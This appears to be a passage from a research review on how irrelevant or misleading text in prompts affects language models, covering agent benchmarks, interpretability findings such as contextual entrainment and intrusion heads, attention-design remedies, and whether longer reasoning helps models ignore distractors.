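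Giving this reward requires knowing which information is useful, which is easy when the researchers wrote the hint and harder with ordinary documents. The reward also depends on what the model writes down, so it encourages the model to quote the right passage but doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on that passage. The higher scores suggest that the answer often does. A direct test would be to change the quoted passage and see whether the answer changes.

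### Agents with unreliable information

Agents collect much of their own input, so a mistake about what matters can affect what they read next. When Lee and colleagues gave models tools such as a search function and a calculator, scores rose on clean problems, but with each of the three kinds of noise the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers suggest that agents trust tool output too readily, carry early mistakes into later steps and run further searches based on misleading text, though they didn't test these explanations separately.

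Small effects can also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has to get all 20 steps of a task right and can't correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task 82% of the time. If noise reduces the rate per step to 97%, the completion rate falls to 54%. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this calculation may overstate the damage.

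In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 25 professional tasks, in areas such as banking and law, and 25 tasks that use ordinary software. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the information from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score on the professional tasks and 12.6% on the software tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%, while some other models lost around half their score on one of the two sets. The exact figures for individual models are uncertain because each model attempted each unaltered task only once, and one software task is worth 4 points, about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's entire drop on that set.

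These losses combine all three types of alteration. Xu and colleagues compared the types for only five of the models, not including GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Irrelevant additions caused the largest losses on the professional tasks, and missing information caused the largest losses on the software tasks.

The researchers also read the records of 30 altered runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed although it had completed the unaltered version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. Since all 30 runs failed, they don't show how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered.

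*DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents on 100 questions that they could answer only by combining several records. One question was which supplier had both a current safety certificate and a perfect delivery record for March. Two separate sets of records led to the right company. The researchers then added one trade-magazine article that named a wrong company.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 96.3% to 26.0%, although all the correct records were still available. The agents often found some of these records but still accepted the article's answer. A general instruction to check claims helped only partly. The article is misleading evidence rather than irrelevant text, like the false passages in MisleadQA. But the agents also neglected relevant records, because they tended to search less once they had found a direct answer.

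### What remains in the strongest models

Stronger models can benefit substantially from search even when the results are messy. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of them correctly without search results and only 11.0% with them, while GPT-5 improved from 37.8% without search to 63.8% with it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 ran its own searches while DeepSeek-R1 had to use results that the researchers put in its prompt. On a harder subset, GPT-5 answered only 43.2% correctly with search.

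None of these studies measures how distractors affect the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Pages of nonsense barely changed the average accuracy of the slightly older GPT-5.5, but it lost 4 to 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, depending on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat worse as an agent when information was altered, but it is unclear how many of the failures came from irrelevant material. The strongest evidence of a serious remaining weakness comes from tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with plausible but false documents.

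Newer models are inconsistent even without distractors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, in groups of four closely related versions, choosing questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly. The best five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, but all 16 answers to a group (four to each version) were correct only 85.8% of the time. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes evenly across the questions, it would get all 16 right about 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in particular groups. Because strong models still vary in this way, measuring a distractor's effect requires repeated answers with and without it.

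## How irrelevant text changes the computation inside a model

Pages of made-up words in a prompt can make a model answer 19 when asked to add 11 and 9. To find out how this happens, researchers run a model with and without the irrelevant text and compare its internal activations. This requires access to the model's parameters, so most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the logit of "Berlin", the correct next word, changed.

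| Kind of text | Text in front of the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Longer irrelevant sentence | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
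| States a false answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If a token's logit changes by c, its odds against any token whose logit stays the same are multiplied by exp(c). "Computers are useful" therefore cuts the odds of "Berlin" against such a token to about a third of their previous value, and the sentence that states the answer multiplies them by about 120. Although the capital of France has no bearing on the capital of Germany, the sentence about it also helps, probably because it shows that the next word should be a city.

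Averaged over many facts, a short irrelevant statement lowered the logit of the right answer by 0.4 to 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Irrelevant passages of about 100 tokens lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9 in all five models.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a token a higher logit merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Irrelevant text could therefore do harm by making its own words more likely as answers. The effect occurred even when the earlier text was a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. The word's probability often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually stayed low because it typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001.

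Entrainment resembles induction, a behaviour researchers already knew about, in which a model that has processed "A B" predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Unlike induction, entrainment doesn't need a repeated cue such as "A".

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch and trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. Adding a fact about another country's capital moved that city from about 1,757th place among the model's possible next tokens to 38th. With the 36 heads off, the same fact moved it only to about 1,290th. The correct answer ranked first with or without the extra fact and with the heads on or off, so entrainment was strong in this test but didn't cause mistakes.

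The search selected a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each kind of fact, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each kind. Zheng and Shi (2026) dispute this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. Working mainly with the same model, they selected 80 heads for each of 19 kinds of fact, and another 80 using a mixture of all 19. On average, turning off the mixed set countered the distractor slightly better than turning off the set selected for that kind of fact. The specific sets also shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Much of the mechanism therefore seems common to many kinds of fact.

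Whole sentences show the same effect. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that putting a sentence in the prompt makes it more likely as a response. In six of the models, turning off a shared set of 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved this increase. This also raised average accuracy on questions with a distracting sentence from 60.7% to 64.5%, but lowered accuracy on questions without one by 2.3 points.

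Instruction tuning made a bigger difference. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only been pretrained, fell from 79.4% to 44.7% accuracy when a true statement about a different subject came before the question. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Most studies of what happens inside models use base models, so they may well exaggerate the problem for the assistants people use.

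The effect of model size is less clear. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. When the prompt stated a false answer, that answer's logit rose by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. When the prompt contained a random word, that word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. So the larger models were less affected by false claims but more prone to repeating meaningless words. Liu and Chu, however, found that the boost to a false sentence grew slightly with size, so the trend may depend on whether one measures a word or a sentence. We can't infer much from either result about frontier models, which are far larger and have had much more training.

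### How a head contributes to an answer

Entrainment explains why "Computers" becomes more likely, but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls. Raising one word's logit lowers the probability of the other words through the softmax but leaves their logits unchanged, so something else must be lowering the logit of "Berlin".

The model predicts the next word from the list of numbers at the last position in the prompt, which here is the word "is". Each attention head h adds its own output to that list:

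o_h = sum over positions p of α_p × W_O W_V x_p

Here α_p is the attention that the last position gives to position p, and x_p is the list of numbers at position p. W_V and W_O are tables of parameters that determine what the head passes on. Irrelevant text can therefore change a head's output by changing where the attention goes or by changing the numbers at the positions the head reads.

After the final layer, the model compares the finished list with another list of numbers, u_t, for each token t. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products to get the token's logit. The finished list is a sum of contributions, so researchers can make the same comparison for a single head. This is direct logit attribution:

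DLA_h(t) = o_h · u_t

If a head's output is (2, 1) and the list for "Berlin" is (1, −0.5), the head contributes 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5 to "Berlin". This measure leaves out a rescaling step and the head's effects through later layers. Researchers can use it to find where a change appears, but they have to alter the head's output to find out whether the change affects the model's answer.

### What stays intact

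As a model processes a country's name, such as "Germany", components called MLPs, which work on each position separately, add information associated with that country. Kukreja and colleagues measured this information and found it practically unchanged when an irrelevant sentence came first. The MLPs also add associated information to the irrelevant words, such as "Computers", in much the same way.

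Some heads then copy the irrelevant words to the last position. To check this, the researchers kept a head's attention fixed and replaced the content it read at one position with that of a different word. The head's output shifted towards the new word. This wasn't induction, because the prompts contained no repeated cue. These heads copy much more strongly when there is a cue: in separate prompts with a repeated cue, removing it left only 7% to 26% of the copying.

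Other heads largely ignore irrelevant text. The researchers picked out ten heads in the middle layers that read the answer when a sentence states it. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to the correct answer there, and only about 1% to unrelated text. So parts of the model separate relevant from irrelevant text quite well, but irrelevant text still makes the model's answer worse. A model doesn't seem to have a single judgment of relevance that controls all its processing.

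The researchers next used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values in one run with those from another. They ran the model with the irrelevant text, but replaced the last-position outputs of all the heads in the middle third of the layers with those from a run without the text. In every model except Qwen, this restored 41% to 90% of what the right answer's logit had lost. But when the text stated the answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit in those models. Just stopping these heads from reading the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, so most of the harm must reach their outputs indirectly.

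### Intrusion heads

To find the particular heads involved, the researchers gave each one an intrusion score. For each question, they multiplied the head's attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer, then averaged over N questions:

s(h) = (1/N) × sum over questions i of a_i × max(0, DLA_i without the text − DLA_i with it)

Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to "Computers are useful" and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.3. This question adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the sum. It would add nothing if the head gave no attention to the text or if the head's contribution to "Berlin" rose.

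The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. Most are in the last third of the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top twenty are among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This is weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because two unrelated sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. But it does show that the intrusion score isn't just another way of identifying the same heads.

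A head's output is a sum over positions, so the researchers could split it into P, the part from the irrelevant text, and U, the part from everything else. The table shows how a short irrelevant statement changed the direct contributions of twenty intrusion heads in each model, excluding heads that are important for reading answers from helpful text. The models' scales differ, so figures can be compared only within a row.

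| Model | Change for the right answer | Of which P | Change for the irrelevant words | Of which P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The irrelevant text mostly adds support for its own words and directly removes almost none from the right answer. The right answer loses support because the question contributes less to it.

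Attention weights add up to one, so attention to the irrelevant text has to come from other positions in the prompt. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it came from a marker at the start of the prompt, which contributes very little to either word. The question therefore lost little attention, and it probably contributed less because earlier layers had already changed the numbers at its positions. In GPT-2 XL, less than half of the attention came from the marker, so lost attention may explain more of the drop in the question's contribution.

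Much of the right answer's lost support may come from having extra text in the prompt rather than from what that text says. When the researchers compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, the irrelevant words still gained support, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. This looks more like interference than a mistaken judgment that computers matter to the question.

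The intrusion heads affect the final prediction. For the 100-token passages, restoring the original outputs of the twenty highest-scoring heads recovered between 22.5% and 73.6% of the lost logit, depending on the model. Restoring comparison sets of twenty other heads recovered at most 14.3%.

### What happens when a head can't read the irrelevant text

Restoring a head's original output requires a second run without the irrelevant text. A simpler method is to mask that text so that the intrusion heads can't attend to it from the last position.

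Suppose the irrelevant text gets a share a of a head's attention. Masking it removes that share from the softmax's total and leaves 1 − a, so every remaining weight becomes 1 / (1 − a) times as large. The head's output changes from

P + U to U / (1 − a).

With a = 0.4, the new output is U / 0.6, or about 1.67U. If U had contributed 0.6 to "Berlin" and P had contributed 0.5 to "Computers", masking would raise U's contribution to 1.0 and reduce P's to zero. This assumes the head's inputs stay the same, which may not be true when the mask also changes heads in earlier layers.

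If the only change were that the question lost attention in proportion to a, the mask would exactly restore the question's contribution. But if earlier layers have already changed the numbers, the mask amplifies the changed numbers without correcting them.

On the simple factual questions with 100-token irrelevant passages, masking changed the probability of the right answer by only about 2% in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and lowered it in two of the three. The largest effect was in GPT-2 XL, where masking raised the probability by about 32%.

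### Recovering lost accuracy

The results were much better on four harder tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC contain mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. HotpotQA contains questions that require two Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA contains questions about medical abstracts. The researchers added irrelevant passages to both. They used the simple factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, excluding heads that matter for reading answers from helpful text, and masked the same heads on every task. The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each method recovered.

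| Task | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked, including some that read helpful text | State at the last position replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking about 1% of the heads recovered an impressive 57% of the lost accuracy on average, but the recovery varied widely. Eight irrelevant passages lowered Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA from 72% to 24%, and the mask raised it to 58%, recovering 71% of the loss. With four irrelevant passages, accuracy fell to 40% and the mask raised it only to 42%, recovering 6% of the loss. The paper also gives a second figure for the ten-head mask on PubMedQA, 45.3%, which would lower the average recovery to about 52%. The reported results don't include a test that masks ten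 random heads on these tasks, so they don't show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right heads.

The 97.6% figure comes from replacing the entire list of numbers at the last position with the list from a run without the irrelevant text, each time the model produces a token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the replacement was made at layer 30. Very little computation remains after that layer, so the model unsurprisingly gives almost the same answers as it does without the irrelevant text. The result shows that the harm passes through the last position, but it doesn't show where the harm begins.

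Using the mask also requires knowing which text is context. When a prompt contained both a helpful sentence and an irrelevant one, masking both made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A system that could already identify the irrelevant sentence could delete it instead. The mask is therefore most useful as evidence about how the interference works.

The main results come from base models with about 7 billion parameters. In one instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, six of the ten selected heads were the same as in the base model, but the mask again had very little effect on factual questions. The researchers replaced the state at the last position in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but didn't test the mask on these. Their measurements also don't explain how training produced the intrusion heads.

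### Attention diversion

Typing errors also draw a model's attention to unhelpful parts of a prompt. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling such as "porblem" breaks into unusual pieces. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that these pieces often attract a disproportionate share of attention, which they call attention diversion. Swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" also made the prompts longer, but accuracy fell only to 84.0%.

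This could mean the models fail because they attend to the wrong tokens. To test that, the researchers ran models on misspelled problems while restoring the original attention, the original content of the tokens, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered. A negative number means accuracy fell further.

| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
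|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Each result comes from only 100 problems, and Qwen's percentages are especially unreliable because its accuracy had fallen by only 14 points. But restoring attention alone didn't help any of the models. This may be because a head's output is attention multiplied by content, so the head passes on a damaged number even when its attention is perfect.

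The researchers also misspelled words in either the useful part of a problem or an irrelevant sentence in it. Errors in the useful part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points. Errors in the irrelevant sentence also diverted attention, but they lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. In this test, misspellings did most of their damage by removing information the model needed, and little by drawing attention.

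Misspellings damage the question itself, while irrelevant sentences leave its wording intact, so attention diversion and intrusion have different causes. Controlling where a model attends fixes at most part of either problem. When Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to unusual-looking tokens, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by up to 31 points, probably because the models were using those tokens to work out the original words.

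### Prompts and designs that reduce distraction

An easier approach is to clean up the text or warn the model about it. Zhu and colleagues tried both for typing errors, using Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Warning the model that the text might contain errors made it less accurate in all four combinations of task and type of error. Asking it to correct the text first recovered half of the accuracy lost to mistyped letters on the mathematics problems. The same method reduced accuracy from 73% to 13% on passages with mistyped letters, because the model rewrote information that the questions depended on. These tests covered only typing errors and one small model, so they don't rule out better results with irrelevant sentences. Cleaning up noisy mathematics problems helped the models in GSM-Noise.

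Researchers have also redesigned attention itself. The design in *Differential Transformer* (2024) calculates two sets of attention weights and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

weight = first weight − λ × second weight

The model learns the value of λ in training. Suppose λ is 0.8, the first set gives 0.30 to a useful sentence and 0.20 to an irrelevant one, and the second gives them 0.05 and 0.20. Subtracting λ times the second set from the first leaves the useful sentence with 0.26 and the irrelevant one with 0.04. The idea is that both sets contain the same noise, so the subtraction cancels it, much as noise-cancelling headphones do.

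The researchers trained models of this kind and ordinary transformers, both with about 3 billion parameters. In one test, the text gave a number for each of six cities, and the models had to retrieve the numbers for two of them. The ordinary model was right 55% of the time and the new one 85%. When the answer was at the end of the text, 49% of the ordinary model's attention went to irrelevant material, compared with 1% of the new model's.

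The design seems to work, but perhaps not for the reason its inventors gave. *NDT* (2026) proposes that the two sets of weights help because they specialize in different aspects of the text, and it combines them constructively instead of using one to cancel the other.

The first version also needed significantly more computation and memory than ordinary attention, despite having the same number of parameters, according to *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025). Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research then introduced *Differential Transformer V2*, which generates text as fast as an ordinary transformer and trains more stably. It also calculates λ separately for each token and head, so the amount of subtraction can vary with the text.

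*Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) proposes a design that sets attention weights to zero when they fall below a threshold, which depends on the length of the text. More than 99% of the weights become exactly zero, and performance stays competitive on standard and long-text tests. A token with zero weight in an attention head can't directly affect that head's output, but the model still has to learn which tokens to keep. It's unclear whether any leading models use designs like this, since companies rarely publish such details.

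## Whether longer reasoning helps a model ignore distractors

Many current models work through a problem in text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A longer trace could make distractors either less or more harmful. The model has more chances to notice that it wrongly added the price to the number of chairs, but also more chances to find a use for the price after ignoring it.

Whether longer reasoning helps or hurts depends partly on how often the distractor affects the model's immediate answers. Suppose that at each step, a model that is ignoring a distractor has a 5% chance of starting to use it, and a model that is using it has a 20% chance of dropping it. After many steps, the model will be using the distractor 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of the time, whether or not it used it at first. Longer reasoning therefore helps if the distractor would have made 40% of the model's immediate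 answers wrong, but hurts if those answers were almost always right.

### Counting an apple and an orange

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine 2025 models on easy questions. A prompt says, for example, that you have an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The researchers put one to five distractors between the opening statement and the question. Some contain numbers, such as a probability, and others are snippets of Python code that suggest another way to count.

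They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first, they told the model how many tokens of reasoning to write and that it must use them all, except with OpenAI's models, where they used the built-in effort settings. In the second, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, ranked them by reasoning length, and compared the average accuracy at each rank.

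With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, whether or not researchers set a reasoning budget. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it did not fall this way when researchers set a budget. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 barely changed, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter reasoning traces. When the distractors were Python code, larger budgets lowered Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% and raised o3's, though o3 remained less accurate than Opus 4.

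In the reasoning traces, models often focused on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and longer reasoning gives a model more time to do so.

Longer reasoning lowered accuracy substantially only when the distractors looked like part of the problem. When Gema and colleagues used philosophical remarks or claims about cognitive bias instead, accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. Longer reasoning also made little difference on GSM-IC, the school math problems with added irrelevant sentences, but the traces there were under 1,000 tokens, which may have been too short for accuracy to fall.

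### Questions that resemble famous puzzles

A question's style may also lead a model to expect a difficult solution. To test this, Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the style of famous paradoxes. One imitates the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. They told the model that in a room of n people, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asked for the number of rooms, which is 1.

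The models often named the paradox in their reasoning traces and then applied its complicated solution. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets. Adding distractors made the models more accurate, especially o3. The researchers think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, which made o3 more likely to answer the question it was asked.

The birthday question is a less clear case of misjudged relevance than the fruit question, because a person might well suspect a misprint and work out the number of people.

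### Predicting students' grades

In a task closer to ordinary prediction, the same researchers had models predict a student's grade, between 0 and 10, from hours of study and sleep, stress level and other habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades.

Claude Opus 4's training had given it a good sense of which features mattered in this task. Without examples or reasoning, its predictions mostly followed study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely, and its errors increased.

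Adding 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt largely corrected this. Only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. Judging from the traces, the models seem to have looked for the students most similar to the new one and used their grades as a guide. That improves a prediction even if the model hasn't worked out which habits matter.

The grades task is weaker evidence than the counting questions. Larger reasoning budgets made only some of the models worse, and Qwen3-32B improved. When models chose how long to reason, most showed no clear trend. The correlations between predictions and students' habits also don't measure how much a model relies on each habit, because the habits may be correlated with each other. If the students who study most also sleep least, predictions based only on study hours will correlate with sleep too. A better test would be to change only a student's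 hours of sleep and see whether the prediction changes.

### Evidence in both directions from 2026

Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives as distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. Traces were also longer, and accuracy lower, when the distractors were more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not produce longer output, so the extra reasoning probably came from examining misleading content and not just from having more to read. But the similarity comparison pooled random documents, chats and hard negatives. The most similar group therefore probably contained mostly hard negatives, which may differ from the other distractors in ways besides similarity.

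They also gave Gema and colleagues' counting questions to Qwen3-4B. One of these includes, as a distractor, a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model paid much more attention to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits with the model trying to use them, but doesn't show whether the attention caused the mistakes.

Reasoning helped, however, when Zhang and colleagues put made-up words before MMLU-Pro questions. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both its instability and the damage to the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning mode, but asking it to work step by step cut its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the damage to the worst-affected tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

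Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not further reduce the damage to the worst tenth for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 had largely stopped making calculation mistakes, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Part of the improvement may come from knowing more of the answers rather than from ignoring the made-up words. Low reasoning effort also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions without those words, from 81.2% to 87.9%. Irrelevant text has larger effects on questions a model is unsure about, so a model that knows more of the answers will change fewer of its answers even if it handles distractors no better.

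### When irrelevant text shortens reasoning

A model may not benefit from long reasoning if irrelevant text makes it stop early. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five models wrote shorter reasoning traces and became less accurate.

| Model | Accuracy on the problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reduction in trace length |
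|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 14% |

The models whose traces shrank most also lost the most accuracy, but shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much. On graduate-level science questions, an earlier exchange about an unrelated problem shortened Gemini 3 Flash's traces by 74%, the largest reduction in the study, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. When the researchers ran 30 of the olympiad problems many times with two of the models, most of the accuracy loss came from medium and hard problems. On easy ones, much of the missing reasoning was probably unnecessary.

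The models mainly did less checking. On another set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer after 698 tokens with the Shakespeare text and 797 without it, a small difference. After that point, it wrote 1,677 more tokens with the text and 2,624 without it.

To test whether the plays themselves made the model check its work less, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those new tokens 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, and 21% of the time with the same partial trace but no plays. It also expressed more confidence in the same partial solution when the plays were in the prompt.

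As with the made-up words, this looks more like interference than a misjudgment of relevance. Qwen3-32B rarely mentioned the plays in its traces, and when it did, it quickly dismissed them as unrelated. No trace showed the plays influencing the mathematics, although the traces may be incomplete.

Making a model reason for longer only partly helps, so shorter reasoning is not the whole problem. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning traces that the models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt for the second check, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed them. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them. The irrelevant text therefore also makes the checking less effective.

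Training a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on problems preceded by irrelevant text had a similar result. When a problem followed 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, the trained model's reasoning traces were almost as long as those without the Shakespeare. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 91.4% to 93.8%, still below the 96.1% it reached without the added text.

### Differences between the distractors

Hard negatives lengthened reasoning and Shakespeare's plays shortened it, which makes sense because only hard negatives look like answers that the model has to rule out. Mathematical lemmas and their proofs shortened reasoning about as much as the plays did, so sharing a subject with the question isn't enough to lengthen it.

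Unrelated text doesn't shorten every model's reasoning either. At high effort, the made-up words reduced gpt-oss-120b's average trace from 2,041 to 1,631 tokens, but GPT-5.4's rose from 486 to 536 and GPT-5.5's hardly changed.

Distractors can also lower accuracy without making a model's reasoning much longer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models that take both images and text. Irrelevant sentences in the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, much as in the counting questions. Irrelevant objects in the image lowered accuracy at every reasoning length but hardly changed how much the models wrote.

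A distractor may also be an instruction. In the *DistractionIF* test, the reference text contains incidental instructions that the model should not follow. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found that turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters do worse on this test, but partly helped larger models of a different design. So the effect of reasoning may depend on the model even when the distractors are the same.

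### Cause and effect in long traces

Hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning traces and wrong answers. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found this pattern in a model that reasons about images. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right with 500 tokens of reasoning and 50% of hard ones right with 5,000. Its short traces will be far more accurate than its long ones, even if adding or removing tokens would not change its accuracy on any question.

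Gema, Lee, Bae and their colleagues avoided this problem by ranking five answers to the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant. But this doesn't show that length caused the errors. A model that starts using a distractor may write more because it has more to calculate, in which case the mistake causes the length. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar explanation for ordinary problems, in which long answers come from flawed starts the model struggles to recover from.

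This may explain part of DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, which appeared only when R1 determined the length of its own reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that R1's unusually long traces also tended to be wrong on mathematics problems without distractors, while length made almost no difference to Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy. That comparison mixes easy and hard problems, but it suggests that a long trace from R1 often signals a wrong answer.

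Setting a budget gives better evidence about cause, because the researcher chooses the length of the reasoning. But a model that must write thousands of tokens about a question involving two pieces of fruit has little to discuss except the distractors. Gema and colleagues therefore also tried telling models that they didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still became less accurate on the counting questions as the budget grew, so the requirement to fill it can't be the full explanation.

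Whether longer reasoning appears to help or hurt can depend on whether the model or the researcher sets its length. Gema and colleagues also tested models on logic puzzles that require combining many clues, for instance to work out which position the designer occupies. Most of the puzzles contained distracting clues. When the models chose their own lengths, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. When the researchers set budgets, larger budgets improved accuracy overall for four models, and most of the others showed no clear trend.

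A reasoning budget only loosely controls how long a model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) uses budgets to test whether reasoning reduces cognitive biases, so it counts the tokens each model actually writes. Its results are evidence against the idea that more reasoning generally reduces bias.

Some evidence suggests that length itself can reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared naturally long traces from the model R1-32B with traces that the researchers had forced it to extend, on problems without distractors. Accuracy on the natural traces fell from 54.2% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. On the forced traces, it fell from 53.8% to 48.2% between the same ranges. Difficulty with a problem may lengthen a natural trace and so explain some of the natural decline, but it can't explain why the researchers extended a trace.

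### Where more reasoning is likely to help

Reasoning can hardly improve accuracy on the counting questions, because the models already answer nearly all of them correctly without it. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro starts much lower, and even a little reasoning corrected many mistakes there. This difference in starting accuracy may explain as much of the conflict as the distractors do.

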